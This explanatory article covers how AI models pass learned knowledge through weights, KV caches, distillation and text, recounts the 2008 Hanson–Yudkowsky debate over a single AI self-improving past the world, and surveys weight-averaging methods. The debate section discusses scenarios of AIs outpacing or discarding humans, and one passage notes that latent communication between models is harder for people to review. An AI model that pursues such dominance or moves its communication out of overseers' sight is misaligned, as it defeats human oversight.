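# Passing learned knowledge between AI models: what similar models can share, what different training histories prevent, and the risks

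## What a trained model has learned and how another model can receive it

Knowledge transfer between AI models makes what one model has learned available to another that did not learn it for itself. Developers do this deliberately when they average two specialised models into one, or when they train a cheap model on an expensive model's answers. It also happens whenever AI agents divide up a job and one uses what another has found. Transfer can pass on errors and unwanted habits along with facts and skills, so it matters for safety as well as engineering. How much can pass depends largely on how much training the two models have in common.

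Most of the research concerns language models, which are neural networks that take in text and predict how it continues. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released for anyone to download, is a convenient example because its arithmetic can be written on one line and researchers have used it in experiments on passing knowledge between models.

### Where the knowledge sits

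A language model is a fixed sequence of calculations, mostly multiplications, and its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen2.5-LLM* lists 1.54 billion weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training begins from *starting weights*, which are either random or taken from an already trained model. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developers of the Qwen2.5 series trained it on up to 18 trillion pieces of text, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The model has no stored copy of that text to consult, so if it can complete the sentence "The capital of the USA is", it does so using the final values of its weights.

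Developers usually take the trained model as a *base model* and make several variants of it by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new data, starting from the base model's weights. The Qwen developers turned a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions by training it on over a million worked examples, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). A model's *training history* consists of its starting weights, its data and the order of its updates.

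Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, yet a model can use something a user told it a minute ago, so it must also store information somewhere else. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports a test that separates the two sources. Qwen2.5-1.5B read short passages and answered a question about each. It answered correctly on 66.5% of 200 items when the passage contained the answer, but on only 18% when the answer was blanked out and the rest of the passage was left in place. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the weights and any remaining clues in the passage accounted for 18%, and the other 48 or so percentage points came from reading the answer in the passage. This second kind of knowledge lasts as long as the conversation. It is stored in the model's hidden states and KV cache, which are easiest to define by following a single token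 through the network.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, each with a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. For the last token of "The capital of the USA is", the model looks up "is" in a table and finds a vector of 1,536 numbers, the token's *embedding*. This vector then passes through 28 layers, each of which computes a correction from the vector and adds it to the vector. The result after a given layer is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. By the upper layers, the hidden state must reflect much more than the word "is", because the model will predict "Washington" from it.

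The extra information gets in through *attention*, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. (The other part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately.) The attention part multiplies the hidden state by three matrices of weights and so obtains three shorter vectors, the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. Loosely, the query of "is" describes what would be useful to know at this point in the sentence. The key of an earlier token such as "USA" describes what that token can be matched on, and its value is what it contributes if the match is good. The layer multiplies the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and mixes the values in those proportions:

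$$\text{attention}(q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{128}}\right)V$$

$K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of all the tokens up to this one, and 128 is the length of each key. A layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own query matrix. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but 2 sets of keys and values, so 6 query heads share each set.

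After the 28th layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary against the final hidden state, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Suppose it picks "Washington". That token then passes through the same layers, and at each one attention combines its queries with the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Those keys and values have not changed, so the model stores them in the *KV cache* instead of computing them again. It fills the cache for the whole prompt at once, then adds the keys and values of one token at a time as it generates text.

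Both the hidden states and the cache therefore depend on the text and on the model's weights. The keys in a cache are computed with one model's matrices, and only queries computed with matching matrices can reliably retrieve information from it.

### How closely two models are related

A company that serves a popular model to many users runs many exact copies of it. These copies have identical weights and differ only in the text each has processed. Given the same text, they compute the same internal state, apart from rounding. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats copies as able to share caches directly.

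Variants of one base model share its architecture (the number and size of layers and how they are connected) and started from its weights, but fine-tuning has moved their weights apart by amounts that vary a great deal. Deng and colleagues compared the caches of three variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the cache of the base model, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.9994 for the instruction-following variant, 0.9933 for the code variant and 0.9810 for the mathematics variant. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists 5.5 trillion tokens of training for the code models, which is nearly a third of the most that any base model in the series received and far more than the word "fine-tuning" suggests. Caches with a similarity of 0.9933 can still differ in ways that matter. A component that let the base model use caches from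 the instruction-following variant gave no measurable benefit with caches from the code variant.

Models with the same architecture but different starting weights have files of the same shape, so averaging them or loading one model's cache into the other produces no error message. But what each of the 1,536 positions in a hidden state will represent is not fixed before training. There is no reason to expect position 700 to mean the same thing in two models that started from different random numbers, even if both saw the same data. Chen and colleagues also point out that a matching architecture does not ensure that separately trained models represent things alike.

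When models have different architectures, even the shapes of their caches differ. Deng and colleagues paired GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers and stores 2,048 numbers for a token's keys in each layer, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers and stores 256. No number in one cache has an obvious counterpart in the other. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also count as different architectures because they have 24 and 28 layers, although they come from the same developer and release.

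### The four routes

The most direct way to pass on what a model has learned is to pass on its *weights*. A receiver that takes over all of them simply becomes a copy. More interesting is *merging*, in which someone combines the weights of several models into one, most simply by averaging them number by number. The change is permanent: whatever the merged model gains in this way is there in every later conversation, with no reminder in the prompt. Averaging requires the same architecture at the least. (Geoffrey Hinton's well-known argument that digital minds can share far more than human ones rests on the size of this route.)

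A sender can also pass on its *internal state*, meaning its embeddings, hidden states or KV cache, and the receiver continues computing from it. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen such methods, calls this *latent communication*. The receiver's weights don't change, so the effect ends when the receiver discards the state. Copies of the same model can do this without preparation, but models with different weights often need an *adapter*, a small trained component that converts one model's state into a form the other can use. The adapter is permanent, but it stores only how to convert states, not the information sent through it.

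The third route is to train the receiving model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the sender (the teacher). This is usually called *distillation*. The result is permanent, as with merging, because training changes the student's weights. Unlike merging, distillation does not require the student to have a particular architecture, and when the outputs are plain text, the student's developer does not need the teacher's weights. However, it requires a training run, and the student can learn only from the information in the outputs.

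Finally, the sender can write a *message* and the receiver can read it. Any two models that handle the same language can do this, whatever their training histories. The text enters the receiver's KV cache like any other part of its prompt, and its effect ends with the task. People can read the text too. Liu regards this as the decisive advantage of text over internal state, since debugging and safety review depend on people being able to read what was sent.

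In practice the routes overlap. If agents save their messages to a shared file and consult it at the start of each job, the knowledge persists until the file is deleted, although no weights have changed. If a developer later trains a model on that file, the messages become training data and their effect is permanent. Whether a receiver itself has changed lastingly depends on whether its weights have changed. Liu similarly distinguishes messages that agents exchange in latent form from collaborative reasoning that developers distil into a single model.

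### How much each route could carry

The routes also differ enormously in how much information they can carry, and we can calculate the difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens. A choice among $N$ possibilities conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so one token of text carries at most $\log_2 151{,}665 \approx 17.2$ bits. (The model's configuration file gives a vocabulary size of 151,936 because, as the earlier *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains, the embedding table has spare rows to make distributed training easier. Using that figure also gives 17.2 bits.) Real text carries less because much of it is predictable.

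For the cache, each of the 28 layers stores a key and a value for each of 2 heads, and each of those is 128 numbers long. A copy of the configuration on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, confirms the number of layers and heads. At 16 bits per number, the precision of the published weights, one token takes up

$$2 \times 28 \times 2 \times 128 \times 16 = 229{,}376 \text{ bits.}$$

The model's 1.54 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 24.6 billion bits. The file in Qwen's repository is about the same size, at 3.09 gigabytes, or 24.7 billion bits.

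| What passes | Numbers | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One token of text | one choice among 151,665 | 17.2 |
| Hidden state of one token at one layer | 1,536 | 24,576 |
| KV cache for one token | 14,336 | 229,376 |
| All the weights | 1.54 billion | about 24.6 billion |

A token's cache is thus about 13,000 times as large as the token. Liu's comparable estimate for hidden states is over 40,000 bits, but it assumes wider models. The weights are larger still, but a cache for 32,768 tokens, the longest text that Alibaba Cloud lists for this model, would take up 7.5 billion bits, nearly a third of the size of the weights.

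All of these figures are upper limits. They say how many different messages a channel could distinguish, and nothing about how much of a message a receiver uses. For the weights there is a neat counting argument, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) sets out. A model with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings, and hence at most that many different behaviours. Suppose it is to store one of $|V|$ possible answers for each of $|K|$ questions, whatever the answers happen to be. There are $|V|^{|K|}$ ways to fill in the answers, so it needs

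$$bW \geq |K| \log_2 |V|.$$

If every question has a million possible answers, each fact costs about 20 bits, and Qwen2.5-1.5B could hold at most 1.2 billion such facts.

Measured storage is well below that. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found that the models store about 2 bits per weight. The figure held when they cut the precision of the weights to 8 bits, so at least half of the 16 bits were not needed to store the facts. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and found that memorisation of random data levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. At the two measured rates, Qwen2.5-1.5B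 would store 3.1 to 5.5 billion bits, between an eighth and somewhat under a quarter of the file. This is an extrapolation, since neither figure came from this model and the two studies measured slightly different things. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives one direct measurement, for fine-tuning. It reports 2.00 bits per weight in a small set of extra weights trained on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The highest reading came from the largest dataset, so the true capacity may be greater.

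Raw size is an even more misleading measure of the information in internal state. The text and the weights fully determine a KV cache, so an exact copy of the sender could rebuild the cache from the text. To that copy, the 229 million bits of cache for 1,000 tokens contain no more information than the 17,200 bits of text, and receiving the cache only saves it the work of reading. The copy could not rebuild the cache from a short summary, because the summary would leave things out. A cache can contain something the receiver could not have worked out from the same text only if the sender's weights differ from the receiver's, but the more they differ, the less likely the receiver is to be able to use the cache. A receiver also may not use what it gets, so experimenters swap in the wrong message to see whether the answers change.

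## The 2008 dispute over whether AIs could trade what they learn

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether AIs would be able to pass on what they had learned. Hanson is an economist interested in long-run growth. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to build a safe self-improving AI. This was part of a wider debate about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly, in weeks or even hours, that it outpaced the rest of the world. They called this scenario "FOOM".

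Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson was thinking of language models like Qwen2.5. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks for his own work, and Hanson thought computer emulations of human brains would probably arrive before hand-written AI. Both men used the fact that the AI programs of 2008 had little in common with each other in their arguments.

### Yudkowsky's case against trade

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, posted on 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky described what he took to be Hanson's picture of the future, while warning that he might have got it wrong. In this picture, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the population improves together although no member could do so alone. Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely. He doubted that a narrow specialist could reach human level at something like biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs, just as no economy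 can make toasters and nothing else. He also doubted that the AIs could trade what they had learned.

Yudkowsky's evidence was how people in the field worked. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of recorded games, but there was no database of what other chess programs had learned from those games in a form that a new program could plug in. He called this missing product "cognitive content" and blamed its absence mainly on the variety of designs. He could hardly imagine any two of the systems proposed at conferences on general AI exchanging content directly, and he thought that just giving them a common way of stating facts would take an immense amount of work. A programmer would find it easier to start from standard examples and let the new program relearn everything.

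Yudkowsky then argued that a common design would not remove the problem. Suppose two AIs run the same source code, and both see an apple for the first time. Each independently forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are now in effect "written in a different language". He suggested that the AIs could start translating by looking at one apple at the same moment, which would let them identify a concept that both have in mind. By repeating this with other objects, they could build up a shared vocabulary. He therefore thought that AIs of the same design might manage to trade content with a fair amount of work, especially if someone had built them to do so.

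Yudkowsky thought the difficulty of translation probably wouldn't stop a superintelligence. But he expected greater sophistication to make sharing harder before it made it easier, and he wasn't sure that any AI would reach the easier stage before the rapid self-improvement began. He didn't explain why sharing would get harder first, so this part of his argument is closer to a hunch than the apple example is. He added that cheap computing would weaken the incentive to trade, since AIs could share the data and each do the learning for themselves.

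Yudkowsky extended the argument from what an AI knows to how it works. When an AI improves its own code, the change is fitted to that code, and a differently built AI can't use it without adapting it. A general algorithm would be easier to share. However, few algorithms had spread widely, and an AI that could understand one well enough to fit it into its own workings would already be able to do AI theory. Yudkowsky thought the explosion should have started by then, but this last step depends on his own account of when the explosion starts.

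### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered three days later in *Shared AI Wins*. He agreed that AI designs were diverse but argued that they would converge. New technologies, he wrote, usually begin in many forms and then settle on one that later looks obvious. The forms that lost out included steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail. As people learn what works, the advantages of scale and of using what everyone else uses entrench the popular approach and marginalize those who keep to an unusual standard. Technologies that exist only in the imagination vary most of all, so a conference of visionaries was a poor guide to a mature industry. Commercial software developers try much harder to be compatible than visionaries do.

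In the second half of his reply, Hanson argued that a working mind needs a great deal of content as well as a good structure. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. If content accumulates slowly, a group that shares standards will build up more than a project that starts from scratch alone. Sharing would then spread because projects that shared would beat those that didn't.

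In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby isn't a case of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson replied that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and adults then direct their attention and tell them things. By "content" he meant anything inside a system that helps it direct its attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some built-in assumptions but expected it to need far fewer than a baby inherits.

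Hanson's favourite example of shared content was Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand as logical statements. He expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge and translate it into their own formats. Cyc is an odd test of the apple problem, though, because people had written the statements in a notation they designed, so there were no separately formed concepts to reconcile. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might have the wrong content or format.

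### Why sharing would decide who pulls ahead

The two men cared about this because it affects how many AIs would take part in any explosive growth. Yudkowsky explained the connection most clearly in a 2013 restatement of his case. He argued that even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the country that knows most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because discoveries cross borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, he said, because China could easily import knowledge that others had produced. Human ancestors, by contrast, left chimpanzees far behind because useful mutations in the human line couldn't enter the chimpanzee gene pool.

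An equation that Yudkowsky used in the 2008 debate shows how strong the effect could be. It describes researchers who run on the computers that they are improving:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

Here $y$ stands for the progress made so far. The rate of progress is $1/(C-t)$, which becomes infinite at time $C$. Yudkowsky had a whole civilisation in mind, but suppose the formula describes two rival projects that share nothing, one of which starts out 1% faster. If time is scaled so that the slower project's rate becomes infinite at $t = 1$, the faster one's does so at about $t = 0.9901$. At $t = 0.99$, the slower project is progressing at 100 times its starting speed and the faster one at 10,100 times the slower project's starting speed, so the 1% lead has grown to about a hundredfold. If every improvement had reached both projects at once, $y$ would have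 risen by the same amount in each, and the faster project would still be only 1% faster.

Hanson didn't believe in equations of this kind. He said that economies contain many pairs of things that speed each other up, but growth is still usually just exponential because diminishing returns and other factors slow it down. If two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, a leader that starts 1% ahead stays 1% ahead whether they share or not. So sharing matters a great deal if self-improvement feeds on itself as strongly as Yudkowsky thought, and less if it doesn't.

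Hanson nevertheless called the question of whether there would be one project or many the "real sticking point". He asked readers to imagine a large community of AI developers with common standards, whose products improve mainly by accumulating shared content. The AI sector as a whole might grow very fast, but it would be hard for one developer to get far ahead of the others. That could happen only if most progress came from deep insights into architecture, and a great many of them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

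The two scenarios call for different precautions. If one AI pulls ahead of everyone, its values determine what happens next, so Yudkowsky wanted its designers to get those values right before it started. If many AIs grow together, none can simply impose its will. Hanson expected property rights and insurance to restrain them, much as they restrain people and firms, and leaks and shared sources to keep the gaps between developers from growing too large. Yudkowsky replied that AIs which shared everything with each other could still leave humans behind, because no one can load an improved algorithm into a human brain. He compared humanity in such an economy to a country in which no one can invest. Hanson answered that the AIs would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would be wary of wrecking them to get rid of humans.

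By 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the many-AI scenario seemed less far-fetched to him than it had before. He cited Hanson's argument about standards and the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms. He still expected a single AI to pull ahead, by then mainly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement, and less because AI designs would be incompatible. If a discovery leads to superintelligence within five seconds, a competitor who would have received it the following week gets no benefit from an agreement to share.

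### The 2023 scoring and the objections to it

In 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong reviewed the debate, including its later instalments, and scored the predictions that could by then be tested in some way. For each one, the reviewer asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Yudkowsky scored better on Cyc, which modern systems don't use. Hanson scored better on trading content and, separately, on trading algorithms. Overall the reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead, based on a small sample.

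The reviewer conceded that AIs were not yet exchanging content on their own initiative, but pointed out that people were often doing it for them. Designs had converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. Developers routinely took the internal encodings one network had learned, such as those of Google's language model BERT, and used them as the starting point for other tasks. They could adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty. If two people had fine-tuned the same image generator differently, they could average the two sets of weights and get a model with a sensible mixture of what both had learned.

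These examples are not equally strong evidence against Yudkowsky. A developer who builds on BERT's encodings trains a new component to read them, so there is no second set of established concepts to translate into. Joining a vision network to a language model is stronger evidence, since the two may have learned separately and from different material. Joining them does take further training, but Yudkowsky had allowed for such a "fair amount of work" only between AIs of the same design.

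Several commenters thought Yudkowsky was right on this point. One thought that averaging worked only for image generators, and that two language models could exchange almost nothing except by training on each other's outputs. Another observed that developers mostly trained new systems from scratch, which Yudkowsky's view predicts and Hanson's doesn't. A third cited work showing that averaging also worked for ordinary image classifiers and language models, but only if the models shared their starting weights and the early part of their training. The first commenter replied that this condition ruled out nearly all pairs of large language models. The third agreed that it limited averaging, but said that there were other methods and that transfer only had to take less effort than repeating the original training. Hobbyists were already improving versions of Meta's LLaMA by training them on text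 generated by GPT-4.

Another commenter argued that there was little trade because most language models had been trained on much the same enormous collection of text, so they had learned much the same things and there was little to gain from joining them. If that is right, the scarcity of exchanges in 2023 is weak evidence that exchange is difficult.

### Designs, data and learned content

The participants could agree on most of these facts and still disagree about who was right, because the dispute conflates sharing designs, sharing training data and sharing learned content.

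Hanson's argument about standards is strongest for designs, meaning architectures and algorithms, and the spread of the transformer fits it well. But a design contains nothing that any particular model has learned. It also spreads only if its inventors publish it or let it leak, and in Yudkowsky's 2013 version of the one-AI scenario, the leading projects guard their methods as hedge funds do.

They hardly disagreed about training data. Yudkowsky expected AIs to share examples and relearn whatever they needed. The more computing this relearning takes, the more AIs would gain by trading the learned content instead. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than extra hardware. Developers have instead needed vast amounts of computing to train models such as Qwen2.5, which learned from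 trillions of tokens.

The apple example concerns learned content, so convergence on a standard design doesn't answer it. The two AIs in the example already have the same source code. An answer would have to show either that separate learners arrive at much the same concepts or that translating between them is easy. Averaging two variants of one image generator shows neither, because both variants inherited their concept of an apple from the same base model and diverged only afterwards.

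Training on another model's outputs falls somewhere between sharing data and sharing learned content. Text written by GPT-4 is ordinary training data for the model trained on it, but it also reflects what GPT-4 has learned. If this counts as trade in learned content, such trade is common, but the first commenter had set it aside as the one exception.

One participant in the 2023 thread described a test that would settle whether AIs can trade learned content. An experimenter would train one transformer on data that mention fact X but never fact Y, and another on data that mention Y but never X, then try to get both facts into both models. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this easily.

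## Copies of one model that learn separately and average their weights

The two AIs in Yudkowsky's apple example had the same source code but formed their concepts separately. Copies of one trained network also have the same weights, so they start with the same concepts. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, argues that such copies can pool what they learn in a way that people can't.

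In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton compares digital computers with analog hardware that learns by exploiting its own physical quirks, much as brains do. What such a device learns works only on that device, so another device has to learn by imitating its outputs, which is slow. Digital copies of a model behave identically on any machine, so thousands of them can train on different datasets and average the changes in their weights, and every copy then benefits from all the data. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

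Hinton has given different figures for how much information the copies exchange. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits. A summary of another talk, on the website Stellar Moments, gives a billion bits, compared with roughly 100 for a sentence that one person says to another. A billion bits is ten million times as much as the sentence, and a trillion is ten billion times as much. The abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, gives only "millions of times more efficient". The trillion-bit figure is one bit per connection, so it describes the size of the message. How much a copy learns from the message depends on how often the copies average their weights.

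### Averaging at every step

Hinton's description fits the ordinary way of training a large model on many machines. Every machine holds the same weights $w$ and processes its own share of the training examples. It computes a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the *loss* (the measure of error) rises as that weight rises, and hence which way to adjust it. If there are $K$ machines and machine $k$ has a batch $B_k$ of $n$ examples, its gradient and the average over all machines are

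$$g_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in B_k}\nabla \ell(w;z), \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k=\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{\text{all } z}\nabla \ell(w;z)$$

where $\ell(w;z)$ is the loss on example $z$. The expression on the right is the gradient that a single machine would get from one large batch of all $Kn$ examples. The two are equal because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and because every machine computed its gradient at the same $w$.

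Averaging the weights after one plain gradient step has the same effect as averaging the gradients before it. If the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step, the average of the updated weights $w-\eta g_k$ is $w$ minus $\eta$ times the average gradient. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Averaging after this rescaling gives a different result from averaging before it, so the machines average their gradients first.

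Apart from rounding, nothing is lost, because the copies stay identical. Training a thousand copies this way is equivalent to training one model on a thousand batches at a time. However, the copies must communicate at every step. A gradient is as large as the weights at the same precision, so each copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B would have to contribute about 3 gigabytes per step. Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* that this effectively requires a tightly connected cluster and breaks down when the hardware is spread over several sites.

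### Averaging every few hundred steps

If the copies take several steps before averaging, each one computes its later gradients at weights the others don't have, and the equality fails. We can see how with a single weight that starts at 0. Suppose that copy A's data favour a value of 4 and copy B's data favour 0, but that the loss on B's data is three times as sensitive to the weight:

$$L_A=\tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2, \qquad L_B=\tfrac{3}{2}w^2$$

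With a learning rate of 0.1, the averaged weight after one step is 0.2 under either procedure. After two steps, it is 0.36 if the copies average after each step and 0.38 if they average only at the end. If both copies train alone until they stop improving, A reaches 4, B stays at 0, and their average is 2, whereas joint training ends at 1. The average is too high because it counts the two optima equally, regardless of how sensitive each loss is to changes in the weight.

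Repeated rounds reduce the error. If the copies restart from their average each time, they settle at 1.09 when they average every two steps and at 1.61 when they average every ten. The error also depends on how much the copies' data differ. Two random samples of the same data would have nearly the same optimum, so how often the copies average would hardly matter.

Copies of a language model can train separately for long periods between averages. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method that closely matches Hinton's description. Each copy starts from the same weights and takes about 500 steps on its own share of the data. The copies then average their total weight changes, and a second optimiser applies this average to the shared weights with momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. Every copy restarts from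 the result. In tests with eight copies and model sizes of up to 400 million weights, DiLoCo performed about as well as synchronised training with 500 times less communication.

Researchers later reduced the traffic further and trained larger models. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents that synchronised every 100 steps. Streaming DiLoCo, which the DeepMind group published in January 2025, sends one part of the network at a time while training continues, and uses 4 bits for each number. This cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold, with similar quality. In March 2025, Google researchers found that splitting the work among more copies raises the loss somewhat, but by less as models grow.

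### Adding and averaging finished variants

Developers can also average the weights only once, after training ends. In 2022 researchers showed that averaging the weights of several models, each fine-tuned from the same base model with different settings, often produces a model that is more accurate and robust than any of them. They called the result a *model soup*. Those models had all learned the same task, whereas *task arithmetic*, which followed in 2023, combines models that have learned different tasks.

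Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, set out the method. If the base model has weights $W_0$ and fine-tuning variant $i$ has produced weights $W_i$, the variant's *task vector* is the difference between them, and merging adds the task vectors to the base:

$$\Delta W_i = W_i - W_0, \qquad W_{\text{merged}} = W_0+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\Delta W_i$$

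The coefficient $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of each variant, and $\lambda$ scales the whole sum. A negative $\alpha_i$ subtracts a task vector, which can weaken an ability the model's developer wants to remove. If $\lambda$ is 1 and every $\alpha_i$ is $1/n$, the formula gives a plain average of the variants. Averaging five specialists therefore reduces each one's changes to a fifth of their strength. Adding the changes at full strength avoids this dilution, but they can interfere with each other.

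Take a mathematics variant and a code variant of a network with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.30 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Code task vector | 0 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Both added at full strength | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Plain average of the variants | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.15 |

Adding the changes gives the merged model values that suit both tasks on the first two weights. On the third, the mathematics variant had moved to 0.50 and the code variant to −0.20, so the merged model ends up at 0.20, which suits neither task. This conflict is called *interference*, and the harm it does depends on how sensitive each task is to that weight.

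Several methods are designed to reduce this interference. TIES-Merging sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, then picks the sign with the larger total change for each weight and discards changes with the opposite sign. In the example, the positive change is larger, so TIES would keep the mathematics change on the third weight and drop the code change. The merged model would then have all the mathematics changes but lack one code change that may have been important for coding. DARE instead drops a random part of each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. This leaves fewer changes that can conflict, but it works only if the remaining ones are enough.

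### Loss barriers and the distance from the start

Averaging assumes that the weights between two good models also make a good model. To check this, researchers move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and measure the loss on the way. If it rises above the loss at the ends, there is a *loss barrier*. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call shared pretrained starting weights the most important condition for avoiding one. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so the variants stay in the same low region of the loss, which researchers call a basin. (Networks with different random starting weights usually have a high barrier between them.)

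Song and Zheng also give a bound on the damage. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two models' weights and $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss can curve, then

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Doubling the distance therefore allows four times the damage. Choi and Kim show that averaging does no such damage in a bowl-shaped region, because the averaged model's loss there is never higher than the average of the separate models' losses. They also show that the gain from averaging grows with the curvature and with the spread of the models.

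That guarantee does not ensure that the averaged model beats the better copy or matches joint training. In the example with one weight, copy A's value of 4 gives a loss of 12 over the combined data and copy B's value of 0 gives a loss of 4, so their average loss is 8. The averaged weight, 2, gives a loss of 4, which is half that average but no better than B alone. Joint training would have reached a loss of 3.

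Choi and Kim tried to benefit from the differences between separately trained copies. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which takes images and text, and 136 image-and-instruction tasks. Their method, MERIT, computes each task's gradient at the starting weights and finds the directions in which these gradients differ most. It divides the tasks into four groups along those directions, trains a separate copy on each group with no communication between copies, and averages the four copies once, weighting each by the number of tokens it processed. The merged model averaged 57.0 on eight benchmarks, against 54.3 for a model trained jointly on the same number of tokens. With a 7-billion-weight model and 1.6 million examples from 176 sources, MERIT matched or exceeded joint training in three separate runs.

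There was no loss barrier between any two of the four copies, or between any copy and the merged model. But the merged model had moved much less than the jointly trained one:

| Passes through the data | Distance from start, joint | Distance from start, merged | Training loss, joint | Training loss, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.73 | 5.65 | 0.709 | 1.198 |
| 1 | 19.73 | 7.50 | 0.560 | 1.172 |
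| 2 | 28.15 | 10.11 | 0.370 | 1.167 |
| 6 | 34.61 | 11.87 | 0.064 | 1.330 |

The merged model stayed 2.4 to 2.9 times closer to the starting weights. Some of this comes from averaging, because if four copies move equally far in directions at right angles to each other, their average moves half as far as each of them. Each copy also trains on only part of the data.

The merged model did better than the joint model on the benchmarks, although it fit its training data less closely. After six passes, the joint model's training loss was 0.064, so it had come close to memorising its training examples, while the merged model's loss was 1.330. Choi and Kim attribute the better benchmark results to regularisation, meaning that averaging removes changes that fit particular examples and keeps changes that also help with new ones. This is plausible, although a joint run kept close to the starting weights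 by other means might gain as much. In either case, a merged model can lose much of the detail in its training data and still improve at the general skill.

### Merging variants that other people trained

MERIT's developers controlled the starting weights, the division of tasks and the training of every copy, but someone who downloads finished variants from the internet has no such control. Hitit and colleagues tested merging such variants on four base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. For each, they collected 12 public variants with various purposes, some of which overlapped or conflicted. They merged between 2 and 12 variants at a time, using up to 15 random selections of each size, and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks.

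Of the six merging methods tested, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the base and every individual variant. Its results improved steadily with more variants, but its average gain across all benchmarks was generally under 1%. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 13.07%, on a test of reasoning about physical objects, when a different method merged all twelve variants of Llama 3.2 3B. The more elaborate methods mostly stayed close to the base model.

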